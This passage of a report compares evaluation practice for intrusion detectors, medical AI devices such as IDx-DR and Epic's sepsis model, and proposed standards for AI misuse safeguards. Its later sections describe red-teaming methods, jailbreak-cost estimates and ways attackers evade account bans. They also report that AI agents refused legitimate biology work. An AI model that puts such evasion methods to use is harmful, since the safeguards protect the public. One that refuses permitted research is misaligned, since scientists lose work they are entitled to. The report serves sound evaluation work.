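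The artificial set-up also offered a shortcut, because nearly all the attacks in the test phase that went beyond probing targeted a handful of machines. Participants could have noticed this in their training data, and a detector that ignored the other machines would have raised fewer false alarms without missing many attacks. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this. A language model that writes both the harmful and the harmless cases for an AI test can leave similar clues, such as a particular tone in the harmful cases, and a classifier may learn to detect the tone instead of the harm.

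McHugh's most general objection concerned the unit used to calculate false-positive rates. Ten false alarms in 1,000 network sessions are a false-positive rate of 1%. If those sessions contain 100,000 packets, the small units in which networks send data, the same ten alarms are a rate of 0.01%. McHugh argued that the right unit is whatever the detector evaluates to determine whether to raise an alarm, and that this may differ between systems. AI developers similarly have to choose whether to count messages, conversations or an agent's individual actions. Their false-positive rates are hard to interpret unless they report which unit they used.

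McHugh showed that the laboratory had not justified its results, but he did not show that they were wrong. He considered the project the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison. He also accepted its finding that the research systems were very poor at detecting new attacks, since that finding did not depend on the background traffic. He was more positive about the part of the 1999 round in which participants investigated why their systems had missed attacks. Many of the missed attacks were of types that the researchers had deliberately chosen not to cover and could easily add, which an overall detection rate would not have revealed.

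### Certification

Vendors also advertise security certificates, many of which do not measure effectiveness. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for computer products, an accredited laboratory checks a product against a written list of security requirements. The vendor can write the list itself or use one written for that type of product. The result often includes an assurance level from 1 to 7, which describes how thorough the evaluation was. Evaluators look for vulnerabilities, but they don't measure what share of current attacks the product stops.

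FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for hardware and software that encrypts data. Laboratories check that a product uses approved algorithms, protects its keys and tests itself, for example with a unit test that encrypts a known message and compares the result with the correct one. Conformity matters in this field because cryptographers have spent years trying to break the approved algorithms. Those attempts, rather than the laboratory checks, provide the evidence that the algorithms are strong. If somebody finds a flaw in an algorithm, every product that implements it correctly has the flaw too.

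A certified product can still have a flaw. In 2017, researchers found that some Infineon chips generated encryption keys that attackers could break, although the chips were certified under Common Criteria and the previous version of the FIPS standard.

A similar certificate for the imaginary chemical-weapons filter could confirm that it examines every message, records its verdicts and blocks messages if it malfunctions. That is useful to know, but the filter could earn the certificate while stopping only 400 of the chemists' 1,000 requests. AV-Comparatives also calls its approval of business products a certification, but it requires a protection rate of at least 90% and no false alarms on common business software. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "certification" alone whether the tests checked a product's features or measured how well it protects.

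### What AI developers can borrow

An independent laboratory could test AI filters much as laboratories test antivirus products. It would collect recent harmful requests from several companies, group the near-copies and run every filter on the same set. It would also run each filter on harmless requests with the same settings, and repeat the tests every few months with new cases. If it limited how many false alarms a filter could raise, as AV-Comparatives does, no developer could score well by blocking everything. Outsiders already do part of this for filters that anyone can download.

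Developers could also copy MITRE's use of replays. A laboratory could run records of real incidents with AI agents through several companies' monitors and report the step at which each monitor raised an alert. The test would also have to include ordinary sessions.

Labelling test samples is much harder for AI than for malware. A laboratory can run a suspicious file on a spare computer and see what it changes. Nobody can test instructions for a nerve agent that way, so experts have to judge whether an answer would help someone make one, and the harm may depend on who is asking. Companies also take a risk when they share successful requests and their answers with each other.

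Access is the other main obstacle. Anyone can buy 20 antivirus products and install them on identical computers. A large AI company runs its filters on its servers, and it can change the filters between two tests or suspend the tester's account. Testers can't tell from a refusal whether the filter or the model produced it. Outsiders also can't access the monitors on internal agents without the company's help.

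It is also harder to give every AI safeguard the same test. Testers can give all 20 antivirus products an identical malicious file, but a conversation depends on how the model replies. A jailbreak developed against one company's model may fail on another's because nobody adapted it, which would make the second company's safeguards look stronger than they are.

Live samples are most useful for common misuse such as scams, where criminals constantly make new attempts. Real attempts to get help with biological weapons are presumably far too rare to fill a test set of 10,000, so testers have to write those cases themselves and adapt them to each safeguard. AMTSO's early principles, by contrast, ruled out creating new malware for a test.

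## How are medical devices shown to work?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to review the evidence for a pacemaker, or for a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, before a company can sell it. Antivirus software can be sold without any laboratory having tested it. The FDA requires more evidence for devices that could do more harm. The best trials under this system are more careful than AI developers' published tests of their safeguards, but many AI devices have reached hospitals with no published testing on patients.

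### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA puts devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including most AI software for reading medical images. Class III covers devices, such as pacemakers, that keep people alive or could seriously injure them. Software belongs to a class only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA regulates only some AI applications in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

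A maker has three main ways to get permission to sell a device.

| Route | Usual use | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Class II devices that resemble one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the existing device |
| De Novo classification | New types of device with low or moderate risk | That the device itself is reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | The same, normally with clinical trials and a much fuller review |

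Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, which does not require makers to test the device on patients in advance. Once the FDA has cleared a device, the next maker can compare its own device with that one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) objects that gaps in the evidence for one device can then carry over to a whole chain of successors. Performance can also decline from one device to the next. If reviewers treated a device as equivalent whenever its tumour detection rate was at most two percentage points below its predecessor's, the rate could fall from 90% to 80% in five generations. Anthropic runs the same risk by comparing each new model with an earlier one.

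For the other two routes, the maker needs what the law calls "valid scientific evidence". This includes controlled trials, well-documented case histories and experience with a device already on sale, as long as qualified experts can fairly conclude from them that the device is safe and effective. It excludes isolated case reports, unsupported opinions and reports with too little detail to evaluate. A system card that called a filter "robust" without describing the test would have too little detail to qualify.

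### Analytical and clinical validation

In 2017 the FDA adopted international guidance on evaluating medical software, which divided the evidence into three parts:

- **Valid clinical association:** what the software measures is really related to the disease.
- **Analytical validation:** the software computes its output correctly and consistently.
- **Clinical validation:** the output matches the patient's condition when the intended users apply it to the intended patients.

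One example is a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors have known for more than a century that tiny haemorrhages there are a sign of the disease, which establishes the association. Engineers can validate the program analytically by checking that it finds the haemorrhages in stored photographs and gives the same answer when it is given the same photograph twice. To validate it clinically, they have to compare its results in clinics with the actual condition of the patients' eyes. A program that performs perfectly on stored photographs may do badly in a clinic where the staff take blurred ones.

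Most published tests of AI safeguards are closer to analytical validation than to clinical validation, because they use stored or invented conversations. Even clinical validation doesn't show that a device improves patients' health, since a correct diagnosis helps only if treatment follows.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR is a program that detects more than mild retinopathy from two photographs of each eye. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports that it is now called LumineticsCore. No doctor checks the photographs, so the program's accuracy matters more than it would if it only advised a specialist.

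*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the main trial behind the system's authorisation. The researchers enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices in 2017. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, was the lead author, so the company had a motive and an opportunity to make the results look good. Most of the trial's design choices reduced that opportunity.

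| What the trial did | The mistake this guards against |
|---|---|
| Set the targets and the analysis in advance | Choosing a target that the results happen to meet |
| Locked the software and its threshold, and gave an outside firm control of them | Adjusting the system, or stopping, after seeing early results |
| Enrolled people with diabetes but no known eye disease | Testing on obvious cases from an eye hospital |
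| Had clinic staff take the photographs after four hours of training | Testing on better photographs than the system will get in use |
| Had expert photographers cover more than twice as much of the retina for the reference standard | Overlooking disease that the system's own photographs don't show |
| Hid the system's verdicts from the experts who graded the eyes | Letting those verdicts influence the correct answers |

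A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the reference standard. Three trained readers graded each set of photographs, and the majority determined the final grade. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom a test detects) was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears, or 100% minus the false-positive rate.

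Abràmoff and colleagues write that these results exceeded targets of 85% and 82.5%. The sensitivity estimate did exceed its target, but its confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so it includes values below 85%. To pass the formal test, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the system catches more than 80% of cases, and weaker evidence that it catches more than 85%. Readers can see this only because the paper states both sets of numbers.

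Partway through, the statistician needed more participants with the disease and switched recruitment towards people with high blood sugar. This could have distorted the specificity, because the eyes of people with poorly controlled diabetes may be harder to classify even without the disease. The researchers had planned a correction in advance, and it changed the specificity only from 89.5% to 90.7%. The statistician also made the switch without seeing any of the system's outputs.

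Leaving out missing results is another common way to make a test look better than it is. Forty participants had no completed grading from the reading centre. The researchers recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all 40, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above the 75% it had to beat. The system gave no result for another 33 people because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. If those ten count as misses, sensitivity was 83%. But the system had alerted the staff that it couldn't analyse these photographs, so a clinic could send the patients to a specialist.

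An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, so the miss rate was 3% there, compared with about 13% in primary care. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that clinic staff took the photographs and that participants were chosen less selectively. The reference standard had also changed. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same photographs as the system, so the system wasn't penalized for missing signs of disease that the photographs didn't show. A developer that tests a filter against labels from a similar classifier has the same problem.

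A device's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on the reference standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% when specialists graded patients' eyes on one scale and 68% when they used another, because the two scales defined the disease differently.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in 2018, as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine. The authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, the same group the trial had enrolled.

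### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes the records software used in more than half of American hospitals, built a model to warn staff about it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, which had no FDA authorisation and had not been independently tested.

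Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, then validated the model externally, meaning they tested it on data and in a setting that its makers had not used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model caught 33% of these and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

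The researchers also measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. This figure, the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score, and the model would seem to have found a case the doctor already knew about. The Michigan researchers ignored scores from after a clinician had acted. One of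 them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes the company's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* adds that Epic denied keeping the model secret, saying that customers can see its formula.

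The objection about the threshold is weak. Michigan's alerts started at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, and the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* notes that many other hospitals used 5 or 6. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more cases than the 67% it already missed. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. The argument about the 183 patients is better, because they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. However, staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospital stays to find each one.

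In 2024 another Michigan team tested the model using only information recorded before doctors had ordered tests or treatment. It did about as well as a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Other hospitals got better results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) lists external validations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

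Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. They set the threshold at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so that precision would be comparable.

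| | First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | First version, four systems | Second version, four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Catch rate | 33% | 60%, by choice of threshold | 60%, by choice of threshold |
| Precision | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but it still produced many false alarms. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

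The new model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who had met the criteria for sepsis by then but had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the catch rate there from 60% to about 42%.

Alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect unlikely. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

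In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Devices without published validation

An AI device can pass FDA review without a trial like the one for IDx-DR. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, reported none for 218, and lacked the information for the other 180. Evidence that the devices benefit patients is much rarer. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared* gives a count of three devices tested for their effect on patients' health.

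Some of the missing studies may exist in confidential files that the FDA has read, but hospitals choosing a device can't read them. Even published studies may omit a lot. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found clinical studies for 13 of 43 recalled devices, and details of the study design for only four of those 13.

Devices without published validation may also fail more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as manufacturer type and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported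 validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

Ren and colleagues found a similar difference at first. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the gap was small and uncertain. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely.

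So the 2025 result is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish that missing validation causes recalls. Recalls are also a rough measure of quality, because a company recalls a device only after somebody notices a fault, and nobody may ever notice that a program misses one tumour in five. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require tests on new patients before clearance, or grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

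### Monitoring and planned changes

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer has to report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and doctors can report problems voluntarily. Like recalls, these reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

Conditions can also change after a device is tested. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how sepsis alerts from Epic's model jumped at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Tests done before the pandemic could not have measured how the model performed on patients with COVID-19.

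On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to independently monitor how AI devices perform in real use. It was already looking for hospitals to help develop a method. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

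Evidence about one version of a device's software may not apply to the next, so in principle the maker of an AI device could need new permission for every significant change. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes its intended changes in advance, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Any other significant change still requires a new application.

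For example, a maker might plan to retrain its tumour detector every six months on new scans, and to release the new version only if it catches at least 90% of tumours in a set of test scans the engineers have never used. A similar plan would suit AI filters, which developers retrain far more often. The main benefit would be that developers have to state the passing score before they know the result.

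The IDx-DR paper is useful partly because it reports so much, including the participants it had to leave out. Reporting guidelines are meant to make this level of detail normal. STARD is a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021) set out the plan for an AI version, because much of the evidence for diagnostic AI had been published without such guidance. The finished guideline, STARD-AI, came out in 2025. Its items include where the data came from, how the system was tested and whether researchers looked for bias between groups. A study of a useless device can still meet every item, but the checklist makes it easier for readers to tell that the device is useless.

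### FDA policy in 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed some of its rules by revising its guidance on decision-support software, which advises doctors, and on wellness products such as fitness trackers. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes the changes as leaning towards deregulation, and McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* says they let companies sell more products without FDA review. However, the National Law Review advises companies to expect continued regulation if their software interprets medical images, issues urgent instructions or hides its reasoning. Sepsis alerts seem to count as urgent instructions.

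On 7 January the FDA also withdrew the 2017 guidance that separated analytical from clinical validation. techinhsr complains in *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered* that the agency neither invited comments nor published a replacement. The practical effect may be limited, because the guidance was never binding and the law still requires valid scientific evidence. But device makers have lost an official explanation of how to meet that requirement for software.

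Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's top priorities for the year starting in October include finalizing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use and issuing a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

Generative AI, which can answer almost any question in its own words, fits the existing system poorly. In August the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use it, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, but calls for refinements.

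### Where the comparison with AI safeguards fails

Much of the IDx-DR trial design would work for an AI filter, though other features of medical testing don't carry over. A developer could set its targets in advance, hand the locked filter to an outside firm, and hide the filter's outputs from the experts who label the test cases.

The biggest difference from testing an AI safety filter is that patients don't adapt to defeat the test. IDx-DR misses about 13% of people with the disease, but patients don't alter their photographs to exploit those misses. A trial on 900 people can therefore predict fairly well how the system will perform on the next 900 similar people. The same trial of a filter would predict much less, because attackers keep changing their requests until one gets through. Some medical tests are exceptions, such as drug tests, which people do try to cheat.

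Medical devices also have much narrower intended uses than AI safety mechanisms. IDx-DR is used to answer one question about one disease in a defined group of adults, using photographs taken in a set way. A filter on a general chatbot must handle any subject or language its users choose. The developer could make narrower claims, such as that the filter blocks English-language requests for help with chemical weapons, but each claim would need separate evidence.

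Serious misuse is far rarer among chatbot conversations than disease is among the people doctors test. Nearly a quarter of the people in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, so about 73% of the system's positive results were correct. With the same error rates and one harmful conversation in 10,000, a filter would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught. A specificity of 90.7% can be good enough for eye screening, where a false alarm means an unnecessary visit to a specialist, but far too low for monitoring a chatbot.

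Doctors can also usually find out later who was ill by examining patients again or waiting for symptoms. If IDx-DR misses someone's disease this year, that person may come back for screening next year, when the disease is easier to see. An AI developer seldom learns what a user did with an answer, and a user who got the instructions they wanted has no reason to return.

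## What standards have been proposed for AI safeguards?

The developer of an AI filter has no established guide to the evidence it needs, unlike a company that wants to sell an eye-screening program in the United States, which knows roughly what the FDA will ask for. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them between companies or decide how they should strengthen as models improve. Several groups have proposed standards since early 2025. Some only set out a procedure, while others try to define how much protection is enough.

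### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute published five principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. They form a procedure that a developer can follow for any kind of misuse. The imaginary developer of the chemical-weapons filter might follow it like this:

| Step | What the developer might write down |
|---|---|
| 1. State what the safeguards must prevent | People without chemistry training must not get usable help with a chemical weapon, even if they try for months |
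| 2. List the safeguards | Refusal training, the filter, identity checks for new accounts, weekly retraining |
| 3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient | Catch rate on new test cases, a month of outside red-teaming, automated attacks |
| 4. Plan regular reassessment | New red-teaming every three months and after any serious public jailbreak |
| 5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough | A written argument for outside experts to criticise |

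A usage policy typically tells users what they may not do, such as carry out cyberattacks with the model. In the first step, the institute asks developers to turn this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. If someone then carries out an attack with the model, the user has broken a rule, but the developer has also missed its own target.

In the second step, the institute separates system safeguards, which stop people who can use the model from getting harmful output, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as the weekly retraining, keep both effective over time. The principles don't cover protection against theft of the model.

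Most of the difficulty is in the fifth step, because the institute sets no pass mark. The developer chooses the requirement and decides whether the evidence meets it. Two developers could both complete all five steps honestly even if one's filter withstood a month of expert attack and the other's failed in an afternoon, as long as the second developer had set a weak requirement. Outsiders could still see that the requirement was weak if the developer followed the institute's advice to share its argument with third parties and publish a version, redacted where necessary. UK AISI's full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, also comes with a template, which should make different developers' answers easier to compare.

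### An example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted the format in 1965. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for AI misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't give dangerous help. The other kind is an argument that safeguards keep the risk tolerable even though the model can give such help.

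Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, wrote a safety case for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The example provides a threshold for passing, which the institute's principles leave open. The developer must show that its AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, which it could measure in deaths per year. The example covers one route to harm and one kind of attacker, a novice working alone with less than $30,000.

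Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent this route. Red-teamers then try to get answers to them from the protected model, in any order and with any wording. They can use whatever a real novice could get, including jailbreaks that others have published or are selling. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer). The result is a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given number of hours.

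Clymer and colleagues describe incentives for testers to find risks. Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

Account bans would constantly interrupt this test, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods that the team cannot try. In the main test, the system notifies testers of each ban without enforcing it and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. If a new account takes five hours to get and a tester would have been banned four times, the tester's total goes up by 20 hours.

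The developer next has to work out whether that much effort would put anyone off. Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. In each situation,

$$\text{risk} = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. Experts estimate the first three. Tests of the model's capabilities help them estimate $p$ for an unprotected model. Safeguards then delay the attacker. Someone who would have reached a given chance of success after time $t$ now also has to spend time $E$ on evasion:

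$$p_{\text{protected}}(t+E) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(t)$$

The added risk is the risk with the protected model minus the risk if the company had released no model at all.

As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers must spend two months evading the safeguards for every month of useful work. An attacker willing to spend three months would then get only as far as they would have in one month with an unprotected model, and one willing to spend a year would get as far as they would have in four months.

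| Time the person will spend | People | Chance of success with no model | With an unprotected model | With a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 5 | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes | | 0.125 | 1.14 | 0.20 |

If there are ten attempts a year and a success kills 1,000 people on average, the unprotected model adds about 100 expected deaths a year and the protected one adds 7.5. A developer with a limit of ten expected deaths a year could release the protected model. Most of the reduction comes from the 95 people who give up within three months, and much less comes from the five who persist for a year.

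The limit also applies after release. The red team keeps working, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access before the estimated risk passes the limit. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices who had just gained full access still needed time to finish their attempts.

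### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues write that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are harder to make conservative than others.

Nobody knows how many people attempt such attacks each year. If the invented example had 20 attempts instead of 10, the added risk would be 15 deaths rather than 7.5, and the developer should not have released the model. More red-teaming would not reveal this mistake, because the red team measures only $E$.

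The model also includes only one way that AI can affect risk, which is by changing how long an attempt takes. An assistant might also make a successful attack more deadly, or lead to attempts by people who would otherwise never have tried. In the invented example, two extra attempts a year would raise the added risk from 7.5 deaths to 11.5, even if the safeguards worked exactly as predicted from the tests. The simulation similarly leaves out any effect of a newly released jailbreak on the number of attempts, though a well-publicised one might change it.

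Another assumption is that novices gain nothing from more than a few answers a day. This matters because the hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, so a novice who finds a jailbreak would get about three useful answers before it stopped working. Someone with a list of questions could ask them all in one evening and save the answers. Clymer and colleagues would respond by setting the daily number at an upper limit. That is reasonable for laboratory work, where a novice may not know what to ask until an earlier step has failed, but less so for a plan someone could write in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues accept that the method suits slow harms and leave fast ones as an open question.

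Attackers in the model also make the same requests as they would to an AI without safeguards, only more slowly. In practice, they could take a blocked question to another company's AI. The hours the red team spent would then overstate how much the safeguards delay attackers.

The case's weakest evidence is for the claim that the safeguards will stay on. Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's own policies and the judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months without any outsider removing them. The simulation makes such lapses look worse, because if risk passes the limit after three months and repairs take one, the developer has two months to notice the problem. Unlike the number of attackers, whether the safeguards are on is easy to check. Sending hourly test messages and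 counting unexamined traffic would provide much better evidence than the developer's policies.

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that it is generally more helpful than no model. The estimate of 7.5 deaths deserves little trust by itself, but using the model requires a developer to state its guesses, so a critic can change one and see whether the decision changes. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, reports that working with real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

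### GovAI's recommendations for biological safeguards

GovAI's seven recommendations cover what developers should report about safeguards against biological misuse and how those safeguards should change over time. GovAI doesn't ask developers to estimate deaths.

The first proposed standard is to test every company's safeguards on shared benchmarks and report separate results for each category of biological risk, along with a false-positive rate on harmless prompts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers such a benchmark. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review. The most dangerous set has 249 prompts on topics such as obtaining live pathogens, which a model should refuse to answer for general users. Another 149 concern research that scientists need but others could misuse. The remaining 144 are harmless,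 though some come close to the boundary, and a model should answer all of them.

By the rule of three, a model that refused every prompt in the most dangerous set could still answer up to 1.2% of similar prompts. The prompts ask for information directly, without a jailbreak, so a good score is evidence only about known cases. GovAI therefore also wants developers to report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass a safeguard and how the model performs once they have.

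*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models by the cost of jailbreaking them. FAR.AI ran the same automated toolkit against each model and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, it found one that worked across every field tested for $58, while for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it found none below an estimated $14,000. These prices apply to FAR.AI's toolkit, and an expert might find a cheaper way. But to account for a gap of more than a hundredfold, an error in the method would have to be very large and affect the models very unequally.

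FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a model should withstand because other developers already run defences against them. This avoids having to decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer that falls short cannot say that the standard is impossible to meet, since its competitors meet it. However, a standard based on current practice may be too low for everyone. FAR.AI accepts that passing does not certify a model as secure.

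GovAI's third recommendation is to report on each major deployment instead of once per model. This matters for the 149 prompts in *BioTIER*'s middle set, which a public chatbot should refuse and a service for vetted scientists should answer. A 95% refusal rate on them would be good for the chatbot and terrible for the service. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on routine biology and on tasks with a hidden hazard, likewise argues that the two kinds of service need different standards. It evaluated 16 combinations of model and agent software. Many missed hidden threats, and many also refused legitimate work. Refusal rates varied so much between providers that the paper concludes there is no consensus on how much research is worth giving up for safety.

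GovAI also wants safeguard requirements to rise with a model's capabilities within each tier. Companies' policies usually set requirements by tier, so a model that has barely reached a tier needs the same safeguards as one about to leave it. Suppose the imaginary developer's policy requires a filter that withstands 100 hours of expert attack for any model in a certain tier. The first such model saves a novice a few weeks of reading, and the third can correct the novice's mistakes in the laboratory. The third model could contribute to much greater harm, but its filter still has to withstand only 100 hours of attack. Under GovAI's approach, the developer would specify in advance how the requirement grows and report how it reassesses its safeguards when somebody finds a new weakness.

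The last two recommendations protect legitimate science. Developers should set up access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to biologists, and should add other oversight wherever they relax the model's own restrictions. For example, a developer might remove a filter for a university laboratory but log its requests and have someone review them.

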